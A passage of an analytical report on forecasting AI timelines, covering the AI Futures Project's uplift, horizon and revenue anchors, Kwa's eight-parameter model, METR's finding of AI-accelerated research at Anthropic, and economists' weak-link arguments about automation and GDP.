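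These forecasts still depended on choosing the time horizon an Automated Coder would need. Nobody knew the right value, or whether any finite value would be enough, and forecasters disagreed about whether the trend was superexponential. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) therefore added two other ways to set the required effective compute, and called each of the three methods an anchor.

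With the time-horizon anchor, the model relates the horizon to effective compute and extends that relationship until the horizon reaches the required length. It then calculates when a company will have the effective compute that corresponds to that horizon. Since April, Kokotajlo had required a horizon of one year of human work at 80% success.

The coding-uplift anchor uses the part of the model that combines human and AI coding labour. This part has three unknowns: how much AI helps now, how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty for AI, and how capable an AI must be to do all of them. The other two anchors set the last unknown from an outside trend, but here the forecaster enters the current uplift and its growth rate instead. Once the forecaster has chosen the shape of the uplift curve, a given growth rate fits only one position for its end, the capability at which AI can do all the tasks.

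The revenue anchor uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. The AI Futures Project fits an exponential curve relating the index to the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer, then guesses how much that developer would earn when an Automated Coder first arrives. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and in August the index was growing by about 15 points a year. The forecasters expect Anthropic's tenfold yearly growth to slow soon, so their median estimates of current growth are between fivefold and sevenfold a year.

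Suppose an Automated Coder implied 30 times today's revenue. The index would have to rise by about 28 points if revenue grows sixfold for every 15 points, or by about 22 if it grows tenfold. The model then calculates when AI will gain those points, so unlike a plain extrapolation of revenue over time, it can account for a slowdown in data-centre construction or a speed-up from AI research. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers, which the index doesn't include.

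All three authors give uplift the most weight, partly because it follows an exponential trend more closely than horizons do. They are also less uncertain about the level of uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder than about the level of revenue. According to the August update, the dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

### The uplift calculation

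The simple version of the uplift model has three inputs. Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20x when an Automated Coder arrives. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19:

log2(19 / 1) = 4.25 doublings

4.25 × 5 months = about 21 months

Counting from August 2026, the calculation puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in spring 2028. The next table repeats the calculation with other estimates of present uplift, keeping the other two inputs the same.

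| Present uplift | Doublings to 20x | Wait | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 months | Spring 2029 |
| 2x | 4.25 | 21 months | Spring 2028 |
| 4x | 2.7 | 13 months | Autumn 2027 |

The forecast date is not very sensitive to the estimate of present uplift. Starting from 1.2x instead of 4x changes the date by about 20 months, even though 1.2x is a modest convenience and 4x would transform an engineer's job. The choice of threshold affects the date even less. Kokotajlo uses 20x, and switching to the full model's median of 32x would add less than four months. He chose the lower figure because the full model ignores that companies can also give AIs coding tasks that AIs do less efficiently than people.

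The doubling time has a larger effect because the whole wait is proportional to it. Kokotajlo's 21-month wait becomes 15 months if the doubling time is 3.5 months, and 42 months if it is 10.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's August post questioned the threshold, arguing that however much AI speeds up programmers, the speed-up doesn't show that AI can work without them. Simple arithmetic supports the objection. If AI does its tasks almost instantly and people do the rest, a 20x uplift means that AI does 95% of the work, and a company would still need programmers for the other 5%.

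The full model deals with this by letting its S-shaped curve level off above 100%, at 105% by default, so the curve crosses 100% at a finite level of capability and AI can do every coding task from then on. The stated reason is that it seems unrealistic for people to stay better at some important coding tasks forever. That is reasonable as a long-run view, but present uplift data can't show where the curve crosses 100%, because engineers still do whatever AI can't.

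### Measurements of coding uplift

Kokotajlo's 2x estimate is a compromise between sources that disagree. The lowest figures come from a METR study, which found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x according to the AI Futures Project. People who expected AI to be useful to them were less likely to take part, so METR thinks selection biased the result downwards. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound.

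The highest figure is the 4x average from an Anthropic staff survey in April 2026. Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x lies between the two, but it covers all labour in AI research, and the uplift for coding alone is presumably higher. An earlier METR study found that people systematically overestimate how much AI speeds them up, which is a good reason to discount the staff survey.

The growth estimate relies on the same kind of survey. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25x for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and 4x for Claude Mythos Preview about seven months later. Uplift minus 1 therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, which is about 3.6 doublings, or about one every two months. But Mythos Preview was well above the long-term trend of Anthropic's models, and correcting for that gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland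 and Greenblatt, who felt that uplift was growing more slowly.

He argues that exaggeration by staff doesn't much affect the growth rate unless the exaggeration has increased. This is right if people always exaggerate the gain by the same proportion. If everyone reports twice the true gain, the true uplift minus 1 rose from 0.125 to 1.5, which is still a twelvefold increase. But people may exaggerate their total speed instead. If they always report a speed 20% too high, the true uplift went from 1.04x to 3.3x, and uplift minus 1 grew more than fiftyfold, so this steady bias makes the measured growth too slow. When the first reading is so close to 1x, a small error in it can add or remove several doublings.

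The two surveys also used different averages. The first reported a median for a group selected for being among the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, and the second reported a geometric mean. A few people who report enormous gains can raise a geometric mean without moving a median, so some of the apparent growth may come from the change of method. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wished for a high-quality uplift study every six months for several years. The surveys don't meet that standard, and the METR study can't show a trend by itself.

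### Whether the anchors confirm one another

Despite their different inputs, the three anchors gave similar dates for an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo was struck by this and took it as some reason for greater confidence, saying he had guessed the parameters without doing the calculations in his head. The AI Futures Project cautions in a footnote to its update that the authors may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when they chose the parameters. They tried not to look at the results first, but Lifland had seen results from the simplified uplift model before setting his own uplift parameters.

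The agreement has some value because the underlying measurements could have diverged. METR's horizons might have levelled off while revenue kept growing fast, or revenue might have stalled while engineers reported ever larger gains. Instead, all of them were growing fast, which is some evidence that they reflect the same improvement in AI.

But the dates also depend on thresholds that the same few people guessed. In December, Kokotajlo had asked whether an 80% horizon of one month might be enough for an Automated Coder, or whether the horizon would need to be 100 years. Those answers are ten doublings apart, which is more than three years at a pace of four months per doubling. Someone who already expects an Automated Coder in 2028 could easily find a reasonable-looking threshold, for either horizons or revenue, that gives 2028. This can happen without any calculation, because a forecaster's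 sense of how impressive an Automated Coder must be comes partly from a sense of how far away it is.

Each anchor sets only the required capability level, and all three rely on the same forecasts of chips, staff and software progress to turn that level into a date. If growth in computing power stops early, all three dates will be wrong in the same direction. The data overlap too, since Anthropic's staff supplied the surveys, its revenue informed the growth estimates, and its models helped to set the recent pace of the horizon trend. The agreement among the dates would be more persuasive if people who hadn't seen the earlier forecasts chose the thresholds.

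### A model with eight parameters

Thomas Kwa built a much smaller model to test how much the AI Futures Model's result depends on its details. The smaller model, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. Kwa avoided them because changing only the assumption about superexponential growth could move the larger model's forecast for the Automated Coder milestone from 2028 to 2049.

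Kwa's milestone is the automation of 99% of AI research and development. He treats the automatable share and the automated share as the same thing, f, and makes it depend on effective compute:

f / (1 − f) = (effective compute / E)^v

E is the effective compute at which AI does half the work, and v determines how quickly more compute turns into more automation. People work only on the tasks that remain, so each of these gets 1/(1 − f) times as much human labour as before. A second equation turns labour L and computing power C into growth in software efficiency S:

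growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

Kwa sets α low, at around 0.2 in the middle of his range, so the hundredfold increase in labour per task at 99% automation speeds up software progress only about 2.6 times. More efficient software then raises effective compute, which raises f and speeds up software progress further.

He made three assumptions that he considers conservative: AI never does quite all of the research, extra work on one task can't make up for too little on another, and automation doesn't accelerate on its own. The starting values were mostly educated guesses, drawn from other forecasting models and from asking around. They put f between 25% and 50% in January 2026, with computing power growing 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold. The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. By 2035, research output is typically 300 to 3,000 times its starting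 level.

Kwa's first equation also gives a reason to extrapolate uplift minus 1. If uplift is 1/(1 − f), then uplift minus 1 is f/(1 − f), which grows exponentially whenever effective compute does. His values can therefore be compared with Kokotajlo's. Effective compute grows 13-fold a year at the start of Kwa's simulations. At that rate, uplift minus 1 doubles about every 9 months in the middle of his range for v, and about every 5 or 14 months at the ends.

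Kokotajlo's doubling time of 5 months is thus at the fast end of what Kwa thought plausible. Some difference is expected, because Kokotajlo was estimating coding alone, where AI is more useful than in the rest of research. The milestones also differ, since Kwa's 99% automation means an uplift of 100x instead of Kokotajlo's 20x. Starting from 2x in August 2026 and doubling every 5 months, uplift would reach 100x in spring 2029, a year after it reached 20x. Kwa's date is still about three years later, mostly because compute converts into automation more slowly in Kwa's forecast.

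Kwa reached the same conclusion through his own sensitivity analysis. In his model, the milestone is delayed most by slower automation and by research getting harder more quickly. The relative importance of labour and computing power in research hardly matters, because both grow quickly. He concluded that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. His model only weakly supports such a general claim, because he built it in about 15 hours, took its structure from the AI Futures Model, and drew many of its values from the same small community of forecasters. He also couldn't test it against the past, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. The model does show that a forecast can place the milestone in the early 2030s without relying on the time-horizon trend or superexponential growth.

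### The November 2026 revision

On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. Its estimates were far from expectations based on the August model. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the ECI and include unreleased models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

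Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which corresponds to about 80% of the measured gain. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even under Kokotajlo's settings.

Speeding up progress by 1.7x requires much more than a 1.7x rise in staff productivity. With Kwa's middle values, doing it through labour alone would take about 12 times as much labour on each remaining task, counting only software progress. Coincidentally, Anthropic staff also said in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Using that figure in the uplift model would leave less than one doubling before the Automated Coder. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers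 and one person's gain in productivity doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

The authors now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher at some point in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their calculations for the Superhuman AI Researcher gave a range of dates:

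| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | Median February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |

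The earliest date deserves the least trust, because it comes from a small group of simulations with unusually aggressive settings and because the filter treats an uncertain estimate as almost exact. Requiring the simulations to also match a 1.2x speed-up in May 2026 makes the date later, because they then start from slower growth.

METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration as low as 1.3x. If AI caused 80% of that, its contribution would be only about 1.24x. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. So the low end of METR's range would hardly have surprised some forecasters, but its central estimate contradicted the most aggressive version of the August model.

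Outsiders can do little to narrow the range. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster, Infobae reports. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

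In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agreed that forecasts should move earlier but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If there is no slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

If METR's central estimate is right, the AI Futures Project overcorrected its 2025 model when it gave early AI less credit for speeding up research. Lifland and colleagues considered changing both the model's parameters and its structure, but reached no firm conclusion about which part had failed.

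## Why automated tasks may not become an equal share of GDP

Even if a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, a forecaster predicting when an economic milestone will occur still has to work out how automated labour turns into output. Growth economists tend to doubt this step most, and they usually cite the computer as a precedent. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones, who notes that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. The US economy kept growing by about 2% a year over that half-century.

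Jones explains this by weak links in production, which are tasks that limit total output because doing more of the others can't make up for them. The idea is also called the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that weak links explain most of the disagreement between AI researchers, who expect large effects on growth within decades or even years, and economists whose models show output only 4% higher by 2040.

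### The gain from automating one sector

Suppose AI did all the work of one sector, for nothing and in unlimited quantity. In Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak uses a simple bound on the effect. If the sector makes up a fraction x of GDP, automating it multiplies GDP by at most

1 / (1 − x)

Software is about 2% of GDP, so automating all of it would add about 2%. Barak puts cognitive work at 30% of GDP or more, and automating that would add about 42%. Spread over a decade, that would be 3.5% a year, more than the usual 2% growth in US output per person.

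The bound assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. With that value, total output is a harmonic mean of what the sectors produce, weighted by their shares of GDP. If today's output is 1 for the sector, for everything else and for the total, then:

1 / total = x / (sector's output) + (1 − x) / (output of everything else)

As the sector's output grows without limit, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. Everything else still produces 1, so the total can't exceed 1 / (1 − x).

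Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the general formula, in which σ is the elasticity:

gain = (1 / (1 − x))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The table shows how much GDP would rise at three elasticities. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work at a third of GDP, slightly above Barak's figure.

| Sector automated | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 0.7% | 2% | 6% |
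| Cognitive work, one third of GDP | 14% | 50% | 238% |

At an elasticity of 1 the gain is infinite, because no task is essential. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, at which automating all cognitive work adds less than 20% to GDP. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use 0.5, a value originally from a study of three broad groups of occupations. They acknowledge that published estimates fall on both sides of 1. The argument for small effects therefore depends on a parameter that economists have not measured well, especially for the tasks that AI may take over.

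Both formulas also hold the output of everything else fixed, although automating a sector frees the people who worked in it. If those people and their equipment moved to the remaining tasks and were just as useful there, the output of everything else would also grow by a factor of 1 / (1 − x). At an elasticity of 0.5, the total gain would then be the square of the bound, so automating Barak's 30% would roughly double GDP. Retraining a programmer as an electrician takes time, so the actual gain would probably lie between the bound and its square for many years.

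### Weak links within research

The same reasoning applies within a single kind of work. Barak simplifies a model from Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. People keep a fraction ρ of the tasks, and AI does the rest λ times as productively as people did. Productivity overall then rises by a factor of

1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ) / λ)

If AI takes over 90% of a job's tasks and is ten times as productive at them, the whole job goes about 5.3 times as fast. If AI is infinitely productive, the job goes ten times as fast, because people still need a tenth of the original time for their part. In general, the speedup can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the share of the original time spent on the tasks people still do.

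Benjamin Jones's full model describes a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines. As AI gets cheaper, the laboratory shifts money to the human tasks that are holding it back. With an elasticity of 0.5, this shift raises the ceiling from 1/ρ to 1/ρ², so a laboratory that automated half its tasks could make up to four times as much progress per dollar instead of twice as much.

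In this model, progress depends more on how many tasks AI can do than on how cost-effectively it does them. If AI does half the research tasks at a hundredth of the human cost, the laboratory makes 3.3 times as much progress as it would without AI. Doubling AI's cost-effectiveness adds only about 5% to that, while extending AI from 50% of the tasks to 60%, at the original cost advantage, adds 43%.

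The difference matters for forecasts of the takeoff from a Superhuman AI Researcher to artificial superintelligence. If some experiments still need people to do physical work or can't be sped up, further gains in AI's judgement soon stop making research much faster. If AI can do every task, ρ is zero and this limit on research speed disappears.

### How AI's share of spending can fall

Weak links also affect any milestone defined by AI's share of GDP. If AI did half of all tasks for the same price people would charge, it would receive half of all spending. The price of its work could then fall 100-fold while wages stayed the same.

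With an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold fall in the price of AI work raises the amount people buy, relative to human work, by a factor of 10, the square root of 100. Ten times the quantity at a hundredth of the price costs a tenth as much, so people now spend $1 on AI's tasks for every $10 they spend on human tasks, and AI's share of spending drops from 50% to about 9%. The average price of output falls to (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1)², or about 30% of its old level, so a given wage buys 3.3 times as much as before.

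In this example, AI makes people much richer, but the tasks it automates end up as almost none of GDP. The next table covers other shares of automated tasks and a steeper fall in price.

| Tasks that AI does | AI's share of spending, same price as people | Price down 100-fold | Price down 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 80% | 80% | 29% | 4% |
| 90% | 90% | 47% | 8% |
| 99% | 99% | 91% | 50% |

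If AI goes from doing half of all tasks to doing 90% while its price falls 10,000-fold, its share of spending drops from 50% to 8%. When AI receives half of all spending, it could be doing 50% of tasks, a little over 90% or 99%, depending on its price. A model that assumes AI will earn half of GDP once it does half the work would therefore predict the GDP milestone too early, and the faster AI's price fell, the larger the error would be.

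Jones and Tonetti found something similar in US history. By their estimate, machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Capital's share of income in those years was 35%, 33%, 33% and 42%, so it hardly moved for half a century while the automated share more than doubled. (GATE's starting figure of 10% is much lower because it is based on spending on computers alone.)

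Automation still contributed greatly to growth in total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantity of labour and capital doesn't explain. If machines had kept improving but had never taken over any task that people did in 1950, at least 87% of that growth up to 2023 would have been lost.

The automated shares are the weak part of this evidence. Jones and Tonetti got them by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research to list the tasks in each industry and judge when each was automated, a method they call heroic. When they halved the rate of automation, their estimate of how fast machines outpaced people in private business fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

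AI's share of spending is not currently falling. The newsletter Import AI quotes an estimate that AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by about 2,290% in 2024. If AI had been doing a fixed set of tasks with an elasticity below 1, the steep fall in the price of a given result would have reduced AI companies' revenue. Their revenue has instead multiplied, presumably because customers keep finding new tasks for AI. The forecast is that AI's share will fall when new uses grow more slowly than prices fall.

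### How long weak links could delay fast growth

Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that faster growth will come only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. Jones and Tonetti simulate this delay with a model in which automation produces more ideas, the ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks. They run it once with machines improving at their historical rate across private business, and once with all machines improving as fast as those in the computer industry.

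In the first simulation, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. In the second, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The second simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so its early dates already look wrong.

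Whether incomes explode depends on the last few per cent of tasks. Jones and Tonetti consider three cases: 3% of tasks never become automatable, the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, or machines eventually do everything. If people always keep a share of the tasks, growth eventually falls back to the pace at which people themselves improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year, but if machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. In the slower simulation, the three cases look the same for the first 75 years, so we could not tell from this century's growth figures which one was true.

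Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts much of this framework but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because it expects automation to come earlier than Charles Jones considers possible. The disagreement is more about what share of tasks can be automated than about economics. If the forecasts from AI companies' research are roughly right, machines will take over tasks much faster than they did in the computer industry. Even Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation would then understate the pace, at least for non-physical work.

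### If the human share keeps halving

In Windows on Theory, Barak shows how quickly weak links could disappear. He assumes that the fraction of tasks taking a person longer than T is proportional to 1/T, so each doubling of AI's time horizon halves the fraction of tasks beyond its reach. If the horizon doubles every six months, AI goes from being able to do half of an industry's tasks to 31/32 of them, or 97%, in two years. The harmonic-mean ceiling on productivity would rise from 2x to 32x in that time.

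Jones and Tonetti estimate that the fraction of tasks left to people fell from 67% in 1950 to 19% in 2023, halving every 40 years. Barak assumes a pace about 80 times as fast. He calls the 1/T rule very rough and not really justified, and warns that it ignores the time businesses take to adopt AI. His 97% is therefore the share that could be automated, and the share actually automated could be much lower.

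GDP depends on the value of tasks rather than their number, and long tasks usually pay more than short ones. If the number of tasks longer than T falls as 1/T, then tasks of one to two hours take up as much total working time as tasks of two to four hours or four to eight. Each doubling of the horizon therefore adds the same number of working hours to what AI can do. If tasks range from one minute to one working year, that range spans about 17 doublings, and four of them cover about a quarter of all hours. Over Barak's two years, AI would then go from covering half of working time to about three quarters. It would reach 97% of economic value only if the share of total pay that goes to tasks longer than T also fell as 1/T.

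Barak also considers much slower automation, in which AI takes over only about 9% of the remaining tasks each year. The tenfold rise in productivity that Benjamin Jones calls transformative would still arrive within one to two decades, provided AI also keeps getting cheaper. Barak concludes that unprecedented growth depends on whether the unautomated fraction of tasks shrinks exponentially.

He reaches a different result when he treats AI as extra workers who can do anything. In a standard formula, output is proportional to the labour force raised to the power 0.6 when capital is fixed. Adding 10 million AI workers to a US labour force of 160 million would then raise GDP by about 4%, adding 50 million would raise it by about 18%, and doubling the labour force would raise it by about 50%. If AI began by supplying 100,000 new workers a year, and their number and quality kept growing exponentially,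 it would be the main source of US labour within a decade. This model has no weak links, so it is better suited to AI that can fill whole jobs than to AI that can do only some of the tasks in each.

### Extending revenue to world output

Revenue avoids the problem of counting tasks because customers pay only for AI that is useful to them. The AI Futures Project's path from $20 billion a year in December 2025 to $100 trillion around the end of 2031 puts revenue at about $50 billion by the end of July 2026 and a little over $60 billion by the end of September.

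Reported revenues are on or near the path. Reuters (August 2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion at the end of July. The Business Times (August 2026), in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, reported a figure for OpenAI that is somewhat below the path. Less than seven weeks later, Axios (September 2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, cited unnamed sources for a figure above the path.

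These figures are unaudited, and each is a yearly rate extrapolated from a short period's sales. The jump between the two OpenAI reports is so large that they may not measure the same thing. Even so, the figures have been consistent with the path for about its first nine months, though they would need to remain so for another five years.

Few companies have grown this fast for long. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* compares OpenAI with Moderna, Cheniere Energy, Uber and Google, which all passed $10 billion in revenue at a similar speed. Of those four, only Google went on to reach $100 billion.

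Company revenue is also an imperfect measure of GDP, because GDP counts the value added at each stage, while an AI company's revenue includes what it pays for chips and electricity. More importantly, revenue can approach world output only if AI receives nearly all spending. If AI is cheap and the elasticity is below 1, that requires AI to do almost every task, including physical ones. Revenue could therefore level off far short of $100 trillion while AI's abilities kept growing.

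### Erdil's case for decades

Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, chose a lower threshold and still expected a longer wait. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil asked when AI would automate all remote work. In the US, labour receives about 60% of GDP, and jobs that people can do from home earn 46% of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. Multiplying by four for the whole world gives about $30 trillion, which Erdil cut to $20 trillion because poorer countries have fewer such jobs.

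He then extrapolated the revenue of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used for AI and publishes its accounts every quarter. At a constant rate of growth, revenue would reach $20 trillion in seven to eight years, around 2032 or 2033. But he expected growth to slow. His median estimate for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years, with around a 30% chance of it happening within ten.

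One reason was that fast-growing industries had slowed down before. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but has doubled at most twice more since, after inflation. Nvidia's percentage growth also seemed to be slowing, as its annualised revenue had risen linearly since early 2023, by about $20 billion each quarter.

Nvidia's revenue has not followed that straight line. According to *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (Fortune, August 2026), revenue in the quarter to July 2026 was 106% higher than a year earlier, or about $50 billion of extra annualised revenue per quarter. At the same rate of growth, Nvidia would reach Erdil's threshold in early 2032. So far his constant-growth forecast has been more accurate than the slowdown he thought more likely, though chip sales partly reflect what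 investors hope AI will earn later.

Erdil also doubted that AI could greatly speed up its own development without more chips and data. He argued that research jobs are messier than coding, so AI would not automate them long before other remote work, and that experiments need computing power however many researchers there are. He gave about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would accelerate tenfold over the next decade without a matching increase in chips. METR's findings at Anthropic count somewhat against his view, because AI seems to be speeding up research before it has automated most remote work, though a 1.7x speed-up is far below tenfold.

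His last argument concerns the cost of running AI. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic but, by his estimate, only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at multi-step research. He expected this advantage to keep shrinking as AI took on tasks that human brains do well. Automating all remote work might then need about as much computing power as the brains now doing it. He put all human brains together at about 10^25 operations a second, some 2,500 times the combined capacity of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024. He calculated that AI revenue was only about $10,000 a year per high-end chip, close to world output per person, and that this figure had not risen since 2023 even though the models had improved greatly.

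This argument matters for his $20 trillion threshold, which assumes that automated remote work will cost about as much as people now earn from it. If AI did the same work at a hundredth of the price and the elasticity were 0.5, AI would earn roughly $2.5 trillion. Revenue would reach that level three doublings before it reached $20 trillion. Weak links slow GDP growth, but in this case they also mean that a forecast based on the revenue threshold would overestimate how long automation will take.

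### How much work AI does in 2026

Current evidence on automation comes from several measures that are easy to confuse. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests separate, well-specified pieces of work, so it provides evidence about the share of work that could be automated. The Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is stricter because it uses whole freelance projects and judges results by whether a client would accept them. At its release in October 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, but that result predates all of 2026's models.

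Surveys of firms measure AI adoption. Korinek and colleagues cite US Census Bureau data from late 2025, in which 18% of firms used AI. Those firms employed 32% of workers, because large firms adopt sooner. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of firms had reached 22% eight months later. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

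A firm counts as an adopter even if it uses AI for a single task, so these percentages are far above the automated share. Korinek and colleagues come closer to estimating that share. From records of how people use Anthropic's Claude at work, they conclude that AI affects 14% of the economy's labour tasks, weighted by pay. They assume that people use AI 10% of the time when they do one of these tasks. Multiplying the two percentages gives 1.4% of labour tasks in mid-2026, including tasks that people do with AI's help. The 14% is probably too low, because they count assistance at half weight, leave out tasks with little recorded AI use and cover only one company's products. The 10% is little more than a judgement based on the surveys.

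### Scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues project these starting values forward in three scenarios, published by the Anthropic Institute, and don't assign the scenarios probabilities. The model calculates GDP, wages and unemployment from assumptions about AI's reach, use and productivity. The first four rows of the table are therefore assumptions or follow directly from them, and the remaining rows are results.

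| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Cases in which people use it for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All labour tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity on those tasks | 1.35x | 1.57x | 2.2x |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59% | 56% | 45% |
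| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, capital's share of income rises by 15 percentage points, unlike in the falling-share example. Both use an elasticity of 0.5, but AI makes its tasks 2.2 times cheaper in the scenario and 100 times cheaper in the example. When a task becomes 2.2 times cheaper, capital receives about two thirds of what people used to earn from it. Capital's share rises when AI takes over many tasks at a modest saving, and falls back somewhat if the same tasks later become extremely cheap.

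Much of the 32% comes from additional investment. Measured total factor productivity rises by only 13%, while the stock of machines, buildings and other capital is 56% larger than it would be without AI. Five years of saving at historical rates would not fund that much extra capital. Korinek and colleagues justify assuming that capital can expand more easily by pointing out that AI mostly needs computing equipment, which companies can finance worldwide and build in a year or two.

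The model also holds growth down by leaving out rapid progress in robotics and assuming that new ideas don't automate further tasks. AI's effect on research therefore raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. Anyone who expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027 would have to add those researchers' effects to the scenario by assuming that AI can do more tasks or does them better.

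Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 about what AI would be able to do, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save. Feeding the median answers into the model gave results close to the substantial scenario. The survey measures public expectations, not expert judgement, and answers varied widely around the median. About 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time, even on tasks that suit it, while 49% expected it to at least halve the time.

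GDP figures will not distinguish between these scenarios soon, because all three start from the same estimates for mid-2026 and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027.

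## The objection that assumptions, not data, set the forecast date

A sceptic can reject a milestone forecast without considering GDP, on the grounds that the forecasters' assumptions set the date and the measurements hardly affect it. The best-documented case is the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The project released both in April 2025. That June, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal examined the model's code and published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025).

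### How the AI 2027 model worked

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when a leading AI company would have a superhuman coder. An AI system meets their definition if the company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has research engineers, with each copy finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

Their simpler method extended the trend in METR's 80% time horizon, starting from the 15 minutes METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each forecaster chose the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland thought six months would be enough, measured by how long top engineers take on real work, and he converted this to 10 years on METR's tasks. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months. Both put the doubling time at 4.5 months, a compromise between 7 months for the trend since 2019 and 3.5 months for the trend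 since 2024.

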